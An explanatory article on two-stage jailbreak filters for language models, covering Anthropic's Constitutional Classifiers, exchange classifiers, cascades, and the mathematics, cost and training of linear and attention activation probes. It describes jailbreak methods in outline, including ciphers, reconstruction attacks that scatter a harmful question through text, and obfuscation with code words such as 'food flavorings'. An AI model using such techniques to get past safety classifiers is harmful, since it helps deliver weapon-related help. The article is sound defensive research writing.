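# Activation probes as the first stage of jailbreak detection: cost, accuracy and failure of two-stage filters

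## What is a two-stage jailbreak filter, and what problem does it solve?

A two-stage jailbreak filter checks people's conversations with a large language model and stops replies that would give them dangerous help, such as instructions for making a chemical weapon. The first stage is a detector that uses very little compute and runs on all traffic. It scores each exchange, meaning a user's input together with the model's reply so far, and lets most exchanges pass. It sends the suspicious few to a second stage, a slower and more accurate classifier, before the filter decides whether to block the reply. Engineers also call this arrangement a cascade. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has built one whose first stage is an activation probe, a small classifier that reuses numbers Claude has already computed while producing its reply. Google DeepMind has studied a related design for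 its Gemini models.

The main problem is cost. A classifier good enough to stop determined attackers is usually a language model itself. Running a second language model on every conversation is expensive, and nearly all of those conversations are harmless. Any filter also makes mistakes, and most of them affect people who asked for nothing dangerous.

### Jailbreaks and the limits of refusal training

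Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests. A jailbreak is a prompt, or a technique for writing prompts, that gets a harmful answer anyway. Some use role play, some write the request in a code or cipher, and some start with harmless messages and escalate over many turns. A universal jailbreak is one strategy that works on most harmful questions in a domain.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, designed their defence around universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly all questions and so in effect remove the model's safeguards. They were most worried about attackers without scientific training who want to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Such an attacker has to get through many technical steps, needs detailed help with most of them, and cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, so a jailbreak that works on only one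 question in ten is not much use to them.

Refusal training alone is not enough to stop jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues assembled jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons and set aside 5,681 that used techniques missing from their classifiers' training data. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that relied on its refusal training blocked 14% of these held-out attempts. With classifiers added, the system blocked over 95%. Results were similar on prompts from human red teamers, people recruited to find a system's weaknesses by attacking it. A model with no refusal training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of these prompts, probably because the red teamers had reworded their questions so much to get past the safeguards. Refusal training lowered that rate only to about 14%. A classifier on the input lowered it to 2%, and a second classifier on the output lowered it to 0.5%.

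In early experiments, Sharma and colleagues tried fine-tuning the model itself on attacks that had worked, but what it learned did not transfer reliably, for example from ordinary text to code. With a separate classifier, a developer can also respond to a new threat by retraining the classifier without changing the protected model, the one whose conversations the filter screens. Developers can add more layers, too. Anthropic has since added one in which Claude assesses each conversation just after replying. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that this layer flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flags, at a 1% false positive rate.

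### Thresholds, errors, escalations and refusals

A classifier scores each exchange and flags those that score above a threshold chosen by the operator. A false positive is a harmless exchange that gets flagged, and a false negative is a harmful one that doesn't. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and raising it does the reverse.

When a single-stage filter flags an exchange, the user is normally refused an answer. The first stage of a two-stage filter instead passes flagged exchanges to the second stage, and any refusal comes after the second stage has run. The table shows what happens to 100,000 exchanges in a two-stage filter. The counts are invented, and the share of harmful exchanges is probably far higher than in real traffic.

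| | Harmful | Harmless | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchanges | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |
| Passed by the first stage | 2 | 94,905 | 94,907 |
| Escalated to the second stage | 98 | 4,995 | 5,093 |
| Escalated, then cleared | 3 | 4,955 | 4,958 |
| Escalated, then refused | 95 | 40 | 135 |

The first stage has a false positive rate of 5% (4,995 of 99,900 harmless exchanges) and a false negative rate of 2%. Its escalation rate, the share of all traffic it sends to the second stage, is about 5.1%. The filter as a whole has a false positive rate of 0.04%, a false negative rate of 5%, and a refusal rate, the share of all traffic it blocks, of 0.135%. 40 of the 135 refusals are mistakes despite the low false positive rate, because harmless exchanges far outnumber harmful ones.

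False positives can include obviously harmless questions. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Claude Fable 5 "What is protein?" in June 2026, when the model was newly announced. The question triggered the model's safety filter, which switched the conversation to a less capable model. A day or so later, the same question got a normal answer.

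### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's two-stage filter grew out of a single-stage one that Sharma and colleagues described in January 2025. The earlier filter used two classifiers side by side. An input classifier judged the user's prompt, and an output classifier judged the reply as the model wrote it, without seeing the prompt. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimated whether the complete reply would be harmful, and the filter stopped the reply once the estimate crossed the threshold. Users could therefore read answers as they appeared instead of waiting for the filter to judge a finished reply.

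The name comes from the "constitution" that Sharma and colleagues used to generate training data, a list in ordinary language of forbidden and allowed kinds of content. For chemical weapons, the forbidden side included acquiring restricted chemicals and scaling up their production, while the allowed side included listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry. Without the allowed side, a classifier tends to flag anything that resembles the forbidden topic. A language model without refusal training then wrote questions and answers for the categories on both sides. The team created more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and wrapping them in known jailbreaks. They also had a model invent further attacks, mixed in a large pool of harmless text, and fine-tuned language models on the result. When a new danger appears, a developer can edit the list and generate new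 data.

Sharma and colleagues report on two builds of this system, which have different strengths. The first was a prototype tuned for robustness. They invited 405 people to attack it, and an estimated 183 actively took part. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, no submitted attack got answers to all ten target questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product.

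The second build used smaller classifiers, a longer list of allowed content and new thresholds. The team tried many combinations of thresholds for the two classifiers and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while holding false positives under fixed limits. On multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs, the false-positive rate could be at most half a percentage point higher than the unguarded model's. The figures people usually quote come from this build. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the protected model, and on 5,000 conversations sampled from Claude.ai it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

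Those figures come with two qualifications. The second build was tested against automated attacks but not human red teamers, and it covered only chemical weapons. When the team applied the same methods to the prototype's broader constitution, the false positive rate on Claude.ai traffic was about 1.74%.

### Why Anthropic moved to an exchange classifier

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two families of attack that exploited filters which judged the input and the output separately. In a reconstruction attack, the user scatters the pieces of a harmful question through an innocuous text and asks the model to reassemble them, so the input classifier detects little that looks harmful. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its reply. For example, some attackers had the model refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings",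 and a classifier that sees only the reply cannot identify what the phrase stands for.

Sharma and colleagues had foreseen part of this and trained the input classifier to block attempts to set up a code. Combining the two techniques got around that precaution, because an attacker could also split the request for a code into pieces.

The disguise used in such attacks makes the model perform worse, so its answers are less useful to the attacker. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. They find little reassurance in this, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy even less.

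Cunningham and colleagues' remedy was an exchange classifier, which judges the reply in the context of the input. It first scores the prompt alone, then scores successive batches of tokens as the reply appears, using the whole conversation so far. They needed no new training method and reused their existing input classifier. An odd glossary in the prompt and a strange recipe in the reply might each pass alone, but together they are much easier to recognise. Reconstruction is also easier to catch, since the model often has to assemble the hidden question in its reply before answering it.

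Cunningham and colleagues compared the designs by having red teamers attack both, using eight target questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The red teamers found 13 such vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries against the older design and 2 in 226,000 against the exchange classifier, a little under half the rate. At the older design's rate, we would expect about four in 226,000 queries, so chance could account for much of the difference. The mechanism itself and the known attacks that depended on keeping the two halves of an exchange apart are probably better reasons for the change.

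The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run because a larger model had to read everything, whereas a smaller model had handled the output in the older design. Anthropic measured this 50% against a later version of its two-classifier system, which used different models from the 2025 build, so combining it with the 23.7% would not give a valid total.

### The cascade

Anthropic's new filter seemed harder to fool than the one it replaced, but it used more compute. A cascade reduces the compute needed by running the compute-heavy classifier only on exchanges that might need it.

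The best-known early cascade was built to find faces in images quickly. *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001) describes a program that slides a small window across each picture at many sizes and checks every position for a face. A typical image has about 50,000 such windows and at most a few dozen faces, according to their companion paper, *Fast and Robust Classification using Asymmetric AdaBoost and a Detector Cascade*, so nearly all the work goes into rejecting windows that contain no face.

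They realized that a simple classifier can very reliably rule out some windows that contain no face, even if it can't tell faces from everything else. One first stage compared the brightness of a few rectangles, which took about 60 processor instructions. They lowered its threshold until it caught every face in a validation set, though it then also passed 40% of the windows without faces. This was acceptable because it rejected the other 60% with almost no computation, and later stages could check the rest. The full detector had 38 stages but ran fewer than two per window on average.

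Two-stage filters predate Viola and Jones, who credit an earlier face detector by Henry Rowley and colleagues. In that detector, a fast network picked out candidate regions for a slower, more accurate one.

Jailbreaks, like faces, are rare, so the same reasoning applies. If the first stage in the table above worked alone and refused everything it flagged, it would refuse 4,995 harmless exchanges to stop 98 harmful ones, and few users would put up with that. The same classifier works well enough as the first of two stages, because the second stage clears nearly all of its false alarms, though checking them takes some extra computation. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*, a plain-language account from January 2026, compares this to passing a request up to a manager instead of turning the customer away.

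A first stage can therefore be much weaker than a classifier that has to decide alone, as long as it misses very few attacks. So Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their first cascade low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in their internal collections. That cascade used a small language model as its first stage, which the later production system replaced with a probe. The analogy with faces is imperfect because a jailbreaker, unlike a face, will look for inputs that the first stage scores as harmless.

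For example, a nursing student might ask how the antidote to nerve agents acts on the body. The topic is close to chemical weapons, so the first stage gives the exchange a high score and escalates it. The second stage evaluates the question and reply together. Because they contain only ordinary pharmacology, it scores the exchange well below the threshold for refusal, and the student gets the answer. A filter that used only the first-stage classifier would have refused the question.

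Another user supplies a list of code words that replace the ingredients of a toxic compound with kitchen terms, and asks for a "recipe". The prompt alone scores low. As the reply begins to set out steps and quantities, the score rises past the first threshold and the exchange goes to the second stage. That stage processes the code words and the recipe together, scores them as harmful, and triggers a refusal that cuts the reply off. If the first score had stayed low, the second stage would never have run, and the user would have received the whole recipe.

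## What does an activation probe compute, and why does it cost so little?

An activation probe is cheap because the protected model has already done most of the work by the time the probe runs.

To produce a reply, the protected model splits the text into tokens and turns each token into a vector, a list of a few thousand numbers. Each of the model's layers in turn brings in information from earlier tokens, processes it and adds the result to the vector. Activations are these vectors, one per token at each layer. Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, has 42 layers and vectors of 3,584 numbers, so it produces 150,528 numbers per token. The software that runs the model normally discards each vector once the next layer has used it.

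The word "agent" produces different activations in "travel agent" and "nerve agent" because the model's layers mix in information from the word before it. For the same reason, the activations of a token in the reply also reflect the prompt. A probe that reads them can judge the reply in the context of the input without processing the conversation a second time. Reading activations may also help detect disguised replies, because a model that writes a recipe in code words has to keep track of what they stand for, and some of that information probably shows up in its activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Jack Youstra and colleagues in which probes defended against cipher attacks better than language models did.

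Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 as a research tool for finding out what information each layer of a neural network holds in an easily readable form. A safety probe takes the same kind of measurement, and the filter acts on it.

### The linear probe

A linear probe multiplies each number in a token's vector by a learned weight and adds up the results. For a vector x, a list of weights w and a constant b, the score is

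z = w · x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

The score z is a logit, which can be any real number. The sigmoid function, p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), converts it into a probability. A logit of 0 becomes 50%, 2 becomes 88% and −2 becomes 12%.

Suppose a vector had only three numbers, (2, −1, 0.5), and the probe had weights (1.5, 0.5, −2) and a constant of −0.5. The score would be 3 − 0.5 − 1 − 0.5 = 1, or a probability of 73%. A real probe computes the same kind of sum with thousands of numbers. Training finds the weights that best separate harmful from harmless text.

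A linear probe adds each number's contribution to the score independently of the others, which limits the rules it can express. *GATEWATCH* (Spanioli and David, 2026) gives the example of a decision that depends on exactly one of two concepts being present. No weighted sum of two yes-or-no features can represent that rule. A small neural network can, and some probes use one instead of the weighted sum, though this takes more computation.

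A probe can use one layer or several. To use several, it joins a token's vectors from those layers end to end and gives every number its own weight. The weighted sum is the same as scoring each layer separately and adding the scores, so the software can compute it one layer at a time.

The two best-documented systems differ in which layers their probes read and which text they score. Anthropic's production filter uses a linear probe as its first stage. The default probe that Cunningham and colleagues describe reads all the layers of the protected model, and in their experiments reading fewer layers consistently worked worse. At Google, Kramár and colleagues mainly studied attention probes, which read a single layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's probe also scores the reply as the model writes it, while Google's probes scored only the user's input. Kramár and colleagues list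 not testing probes that read every layer as a limitation, so neither study shows which approach is better.

### From token scores to one verdict

A linear probe produces a score for every token, but the filter has to produce a single verdict. Averaging the scores is the simplest solution, but it works badly when the harmful part is a small fraction of a long text. Suppose ten consecutive tokens in a 1,000-token prompt score 5 and the other 990 score −1. The average is −0.94, and the probe classifies the prompt as harmless.

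Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an Anthropic study from 2025, proposed an exponential moving average instead. After each token, the probe updates a running average E:

E_new = α × (token score) + (1 − α) × E_old

The final score is the highest value that E reaches. With α set to 0.5, which did best in preliminary experiments, each new token counts for half of the average and all earlier tokens together count for the other half. In the 1,000-token prompt, E is −1 until the harmful passage begins, then rises to 2, 3.5 and 4.25 over the first three harmful tokens and reaches 4.99 by the tenth. Later tokens lower E again, but they don't change the maximum.

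This calculation has two versions, which can give different verdicts. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues convert each token's score to a probability before averaging, while Kramár and colleagues average the raw scores. If a stray token scored 20 and the only other token scored −1, the average raw score would be 9.5, which corresponds to a probability close to 1. The average of the two probabilities would be only 0.63.

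Taking the maximum suits a filter that runs during a reply, because stopping the reply as soon as the moving average crosses the threshold already applies the maximum rule. Cunningham and colleagues smooth the scores over a window of 16 tokens during training but switch to the moving average in use, because it requires storing one number between tokens instead of the last 16 scores.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues also tested a suffix probe, which always reads a single token and so has no scores to combine. They appended a short question to the user's input about whether it contained harmful biological information, then read the activations of the last appended token. As that token passes through the layers, the model combines information from the whole input to answer the question. The protected model has to process the extra tokens, which takes far more computation than the probe's own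 arithmetic.

### The attention probe

An attention probe also averages over tokens, but it gives some tokens more weight than others and computes those weights from the activations. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues introduced a version with one set of weights in 2025, and Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose extended it to several sets.

In the version that Kramár and colleagues use, a small neural network with two layers of width 100 first converts each token's activation vector into a much shorter vector, y. The network lets the probe respond to combinations of activations that a weighted sum would miss.

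The probe then uses two learned vectors, a query q and a value vector v, to compute two numbers for each token:

- the attention score, s = q · y, which determines how much the token counts
- the value, u = v · y, which measures how harmful the token looks

Each token gets a weight a = e^s, where e is about 2.718. Weights are therefore always positive, and adding 1 to a token's attention score multiplies its weight by about 2.7. For a text of n tokens, the result is the weighted average of the values:

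A = (a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

Dividing each weight by the total of the weights is the last step of the softmax function, which language models also use in their attention layers. If every attention score were 0, every weight would be 1, and the probe would compute an ordinary average.

A head consists of a query vector and a value vector. Most attention probes have several heads, each with its own vectors, so different heads can detect different signs of harm. The probe adds the heads' outputs and a constant to get the logit.

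The table shows invented numbers for a probe with one head and a constant of zero, applied to the prompt "Write ransomware for me". Each word is treated as one token.

| Token | Attention score (s) | Weight (a) | Share of total weight | Value (u) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write | 0 | 1.00 | 8.3% | −2 |
| ransomware | 2 | 7.39 | 61.0% | 4 |
| for | 0 | 1.00 | 8.3% | −1 |
| me | 1 | 2.72 | 22.5% | 1 |

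The weighted values add up to 29.27 and the weights to 12.11. Dividing the first by the second gives 2.42, which corresponds to a probability of 92%. An ordinary average of the four values is 0.5, or 62%. The attention probe gives a higher probability because "ransomware" has most of the weight.

### Maximums and rolling windows

An attention probe still averages over the whole text, so enough harmless tokens can outweigh a harmful one. Adding 10,000 tokens to the end of the example, each with a weight of 1 and a value of −1, would lower the result from 2.42 to about −1. Training could in principle reduce the weight of such tokens to almost nothing, but Google's team trained most of its probes on short texts, and these probes often failed on long ones.

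Kramár and colleagues therefore designed MultiMax, in which each head returns the highest value of any token and ignores the rest:

score = (highest u in head 1) + (highest u in head 2) + …

In the example, the single head would return 4 with or without the extra 10,000 tokens. The weakness of taking the maximum is that the score can never fall as a text gets longer, so every additional harmless token is another chance of a false positive. Kramár and colleagues also trained some probes with softmax weights and switched to the maximum only after training.

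Another of their designs combines averages with a maximum. It slides a window of ten tokens along the text, computes the attention-weighted average inside each window, and returns the highest. With windows of two tokens, the example would give 3.28 for "Write ransomware", 3.40 for "ransomware for" and 0.46 for "for me", so the result would be 3.40. Adding more text around a harmful passage doesn't lower its score, and a single odd token has less influence than under MultiMax because it is averaged with its neighbours. Alex McKenzie and colleagues had earlier used rolling windows with ordinary averages. Kramár and colleagues chose the weighted version, with ten heads, for most of their further experiments.

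They also searched for designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the versions that score best. Starting from a plain attention probe, it generated and tested about 2,500 designs. An early result was MultiMax with a learned weight for each head. The final design was more complicated and used both the highest and the lowest value of each feature across the text. AlphaEvolve arrived at the MultiMax idea without access to it, which is some evidence that taking maximums helps, at least on the data Google used.

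### Scoring a reply as it appears

In the protected model's attention layers, every token has its own query, which the model compares with all the tokens before it. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons per head, and one of 2,000 tokens takes about two million. An attention probe's computation doesn't grow this quickly, even though each new token changes every other token's share of the weight.

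Kramár and colleagues show that it doesn't. The probe's query is a fixed vector that stays the same for every token, so a token's weight depends only on its own activations and never needs recalculating. Only the total changes. The probe can therefore keep two running sums for each head, one for the top of the fraction and one for the bottom:

N_new = N_old + a × u

Z_new = Z_old + a

The result at any point is N / Z. In the ransomware example, the sums develop like this:

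| After the token | N | Z | Result (N / Z) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | −2.00 | 1.00 | −2.00 |
| ransomware | 27.56 | 8.39 | 3.28 |
| for | 26.56 | 9.39 | 2.83 |
| me | 29.27 | 12.11 | 2.42 |

The last row matches the earlier calculation exactly. After each update, the software can discard the token's activations. A text twice as long takes twice as many updates, but the memory needed stays at two numbers per head.

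The same update can also take the form of a moving average:

A_new = A_old + β × (u − A_old), where β = a / Z_new

For the word "me", β is 2.72 / 12.11, or 0.22, so the result moves 22% of the way from 2.83 towards the token's value of 1, which gives 2.42. An exponential moving average with α = 0.5 always moves halfway towards the new score. An attention probe's result moves further for tokens with more weight, and less as the total weight grows.

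e^s can grow too large for the hardware to represent. Kramár and colleagues avoid this by storing the average A and the logarithm of Z instead of N and Z. Their method depends on the query being fixed and does not work for probes that stack several layers of attention.

The other designs also need little memory during a reply:

| Design | What the software stores between tokens |
|---|---|
| Average | a running total and a token count |
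| Moving average with maximum | the current average and the highest so far |
| MultiMax | the highest value so far for each head |
| Rolling windows | recent weights and values, and the highest average so far |

### The cost per token

A linear probe has one weight for each number that it reads, and each weight takes one multiplication and one addition. A probe that reads every layer therefore needs 2 × layers × width operations per token, where width is the length of the vectors. Cunningham and colleagues work this out for Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model with 27 billion parameters, using 46 layers and a width of 4,096:

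2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations

A language model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so an external classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many as the probe. The real gap is a little wider, because this estimate omits the classifier's work that grows with conversation length. If the protected model had twice as many layers and vectors twice as wide, the probe would need about 1.5 million operations per token, and the classifier would still need over 5,000 times as many.

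By the same rule, Gemma 3 27B needs about 54 billion operations per token. The classifier would add about 15%, and the probe about 0.0007%.

An attention probe like Google's needs a little over twice as many operations as an all-layer linear probe, even though it reads only one layer. With vectors of 4,096 numbers, the probe's small neural network would have about 420,000 weights, and ten heads would add another 2,000. The probe would need about 840,000 operations per token, nearly all of them in the network's first layer, which shrinks the vector to 100 numbers. Kramár and colleagues report that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models they compared them with.

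Other ways of reusing the protected model's work take more compute. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues put the suffix probe at 3% of the protected model's compute, and a classifier made by retraining a copy of the model's last layer at 4.25%. Their figure for ordinary linear probes, 0.1%, is much higher than the operation count suggests. They describe it as illustrative because the true values depend on confidential details of the model.

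Probes also save time. A probe can score each token while the protected model is producing it. An external classifier that reads the reply can only process a token after it has been produced, which adds a delay of at least one pass through the classifier. The suffix probe saves less time because the protected model also has to process the appended question.

### What the operation count leaves out

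The count assumes that the probe has access to the activations. Serving software, which runs a model for many users at once, normally passes activations from layer to layer and outputs only text, so engineers have to modify it to expose the activations. A company that uses someone else's model through an ordinary text interface cannot run a probe, though it could still run an external classifier on the text.

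Those modifications can introduce errors. During development and red teaming, Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could act as effective jailbreaks, however good the classifier was. They recommend testing the system end to end. Even a working implementation may not exactly match the one used in development. When Spanioli and David ran their own probes in a serving engine, 14 of 7,014 predictions differed from those of a reference version, probably because of rounding.

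A GPU may multiply activations by weights quickly, but storing the activations and reading them back also takes memory and time. Spanioli and David measured this overhead by running 1,000 probes at once alongside Gemma 2 9B on a single A100 GPU, using the serving engine vLLM. Their paper is mainly about probes made of short logical rules, but they tested ordinary linear probes for comparison.

In one set-up, the engine stored the activations from every layer it needed and scored them at the end. In the other, it scored each layer's activations as the layer ran and kept only the running scores. The table shows how much of its normal throughput (text produced per second) the engine retained, and how much memory remained for the KV cache, which holds intermediate results for conversations in progress. With a smaller cache, a GPU can serve fewer or shorter conversations at a time.

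| What the 1,000 linear probes read | Method | Throughput retained | KV cache retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, last token | stored | 98.5% | 99.9% |
| Layer 20, last token | layer by layer | 98.1% | 99.9% |
| All 42 layers, last token | stored | 92.3% | 94.8% |
| All 42 layers, last token | layer by layer | 95.2% | 99.4% |
| All 42 layers, averaged over the prompt | stored | 85.1% | 76.5% |
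| All 42 layers, averaged over the prompt | layer by layer | 95.8% | 99.3% |

Most of the slowdown came from storing the activations. Keeping all 42 layers' vectors for the last token cut throughput by 7.2% without any probes running, and 1,000 probes cut it by only another half a percentage point. The difference between storing activations and scoring them layer by layer was larger for probes that averaged over the prompt. For each request, the storing method kept an average for each of the 150,528 activations, which took 588 KiB, while the layer-by-layer method kept one running score per probe, or 3.9 KiB for all 1,000. Both methods give the same answer because the score of an average vector equals the average of the scores.

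Even the better method slowed the model more than the operation count would suggest. At two operations per weight, 1,000 all-layer probes need about 300 million operations per token, or 1.7% of what a model with 9 billion parameters needs, but measured throughput fell by between 4% and 5%. Under simulated live traffic of eight requests per second, the probes that averaged over the prompt layer by layer also made the slowest 1% of token times 8.4% longer.

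A jailbreak filter needs only one or a few probes, so it should lose much less throughput than this if it avoids storing activations. Spanioli and David tested only one model on one GPU, and they did not measure attention probes. Their closest comparison to Google's design used 1,000 small neural networks that read layer 20 at the last token, and the model kept 96.8% of its throughput. The all-layer probes had random weights, which does not affect speed.

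A probe works only with the model it was trained on, because the numbers in another model's vectors stand for different things. A retrained version of the same model may also differ. Cunningham and colleagues experimented with a probe on Claude Sonnet 4, while the probe in their production system uses the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Developers have to train and test a new probe for each model, although training a linear probe takes very little compute. They can keep using an external classifier when the protected model changes, because it takes text as input.

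## How is a probe trained, and how accurate is it on its own?

To train a probe, a developer runs labelled text through the protected model and adjusts only the probe's weights until its scores match the labels. Cunningham and colleagues trained a linear probe for Claude Sonnet 4 on exchanges from the synthetic collection they also used to train their external classifiers. Training on more than about a quarter of the collection did not improve the probe. They replaced the collection's yes-or-no labels with probabilities from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4, but the original labels worked about as well.

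Activations are so large that moving them out of the GPU's fast memory took far longer than recomputing them. The team therefore ran the text through the model again during training, and could train several versions of the probe at once on the same activations.

Training also needs a measure of error. The usual one is binary cross-entropy, which compares the probe's probability p with a label y, where y is 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless:

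loss = −y × ln(p) − (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)

For a harmful exchange, the loss is 0.05 if the probe gives a 95% probability that the exchange is harmful, 0.69 at 50% and 3.0 at 5%. A confident mistake therefore increases the loss far more than an undecided score does.

### One label for a whole exchange

Each label applies to a complete exchange, but a filter that runs during a reply must score the text so far after every token. The simplest approach is to give every token the label of its exchange and add up the losses.

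Cunningham and colleagues show what goes wrong with two exchanges that share a harmless opening. Exchange A goes on to harmful content, so its label is 1. Exchange B stays harmless, so its label is 0. During the opening the text is identical, the activations are identical, and the probe has to give both exchanges the same probability. Its average loss there is

−½ × ln(p) − ½ × ln(1 − p)

This is 1.52 if p is 5% and reaches its minimum, 0.69, if p is 50%. Ordinary cross-entropy therefore trains the probe to score the opening at 50%, although nothing in it is harmful. More generally, the probe's score for an opening moves towards the share of training exchanges with similar openings that later turn harmful. That share is much higher than in real traffic, because developers fill training sets with harmful examples.

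### Averaging and weighting

Anthropic's team made two changes to the training. The first is to average the probe's raw scores over the latest 16 tokens before computing any loss:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it score −2. Alone, the token would get a probability of over 99.9%, but the average over all 16 is −1.375, which gives a probability of 20%. A run of 16 tokens that all score 3 averages 3, which gives 95%. The probe therefore gives a high score only when the signs of harm are sustained or extremely strong. Windows of around 16 tokens worked best in the team's tests, and much shorter or longer ones let more attacks through.

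The second change gives each position in the exchange a weight, which grows with its averaged score:

wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / (the sum of e^(z̄/τ) over all positions)

loss = the sum over all positions of wₜ × cross-entropy at position t

Attention probes use the same softmax function, but here it is used only during training, to weight errors. The temperature τ controls how unequal the weights are. A τ close to zero puts nearly all the weight on the highest-scoring position, and a very high τ weights all positions nearly equally. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1.

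Suppose the shared opening in the example makes up three quarters of each exchange. The probe already scores the harmful ending of exchange A at 3 and the harmless ending of exchange B at −3. The table compares two possible scores for the opening.

| Loss | Opening scored 0 (50%) | Opening scored −3 (5%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy, exchange A | 0.53 | 2.30 |
| Ordinary cross-entropy, exchange B | 0.53 | 0.05 |
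| **Average** | **0.53** | **1.17** |
| Weighted, exchange A | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Weighted, exchange B | 0.68 | 0.05 |
| **Average** | **0.41** | **0.06** |

The weighted cross-entropy gives the correct score a lower loss than the undecided score, whereas ordinary cross-entropy favors the undecided score. When the opening of exchange A scores −3, it has less than 1% of the exchange's total weight, so classifying it as harmless adds almost nothing to the loss.

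Under this weighting, a probe that misses a harmful exchange entirely still has a high loss. If it scored all of exchange A at −3, every position would have the same weight and the loss would be about 3. The loss would also be about 3 if the probe wrongly scored the last quarter of a harmless exchange at 3, because that quarter would have over 99% of the weight. This high loss for false alarms suits a streaming filter, where a single flag is enough to cut off everything that follows. Weighting positions by how confident the probe is in either direction would not work, because confident low scores before the harm begins would raise the loss even though they are correct.

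Cunningham and colleagues also tried two losses based on the running maximum, the highest probability so far, which resembles the rule a streaming filter applies. The first uses the running maximum throughout training and sometimes trains poorly because only the highest-scoring position affects the weights. The second, which Sharma and colleagues proposed for the first Constitutional Classifiers, starts with ordinary token probabilities and gradually shifts to the running maximum. Probes trained with either loss let more attacks through than those trained with the weighted loss.

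Alex McKenzie and colleagues had already used softmax weights in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), but applied them to the scores to get one verdict on a finished text. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) describes two methods for text classifiers that change the labels instead. Qwen3Guard-Stream is trained to find the first token at which a reply becomes unsafe, and everything before that token counts as safe. StreamGuard, the paper's own system, generates possible continuations of each partial reply and uses their average harmfulness as the label. These labels are more precise, but developers have to get the boundaries marked or generate the continuations. Anthropic's loss needs only the exchange-level labels that developers already have.

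### Accuracy on red-team exchanges

Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on its own with about 7,000 exchanges in which human red teamers had tried to get information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The exchanges came only from red teamers whose work had never been used to train classifiers. A language model graded how harmful each complete reply was, and further filters removed refusals.

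They compared the probe with the two external classifiers from their first cascade. The larger was a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, and the smaller used an internal model about a third of its size. They set all three thresholds so that each classifier refused 0.1% of WildChat conversations.

The probe, which read every layer, let about 1.4% of attacks through. It did better than the smaller classifier and almost as well as the Haiku one. Probes trained with either averaging or weighting let fewer attacks through than a probe trained with neither, and using both worked best.

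This is strong evidence that a linear probe can be accurate enough for a first stage, but the 1.4% probably makes the probe look more accurate than it is. An attack counted as stopped if the classifier flagged the exchange at any point, and a flag near the end of a reply may come after the model has given much of the answer. The team also cut exchanges off at 20,000 tokens, so the test provides little evidence about very long conversations. The attacks were fixed in advance, and most probably came from people trying to get past external classifiers, so they may include more tricks that fool external classifiers than tricks that would fool a probe.

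The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, even though their refusal rates on WildChat were equal.

### The 2025 comparison with smaller models

In an earlier Anthropic study, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues examined how large a separate classifier would have to be to match a probe. They used about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about biological weapons and half harmless. The prompts were an early version of the training data for the first Constitutional Classifiers. The classifiers judged only the prompt.

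These probes avoided the problem of the shared opening differently: the team averaged each prompt's activations into a single vector and trained the probe on that, so each label had exactly one score to match. The moving-average probe then applied the same weights to individual tokens. The activations of single tokens vary much more than averages do, so the team kept the weights small by penalising large ones 100 times as strongly as for the suffix probe, which reads the activations after an appended question.

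The harmful part of the test had about 6,500 prompts. Around 4,000 were dangerous biology questions disguised with jailbreak templates, ciphers and similar changes, some of which were not in the training data. The other 2,500 were red-team inputs whose answers an output classifier had judged harmful. The harmless part included OR-Bench, which has many innocent questions that sound dangerous, so false positives were more common than in ordinary traffic.

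Researchers usually summarize such a test with the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots the share of harmful inputs caught against the false positive rate. This area equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful input scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A jailbreak filter can use only the far left of the curve, where false positives are rare, and that part contributes little to the area.

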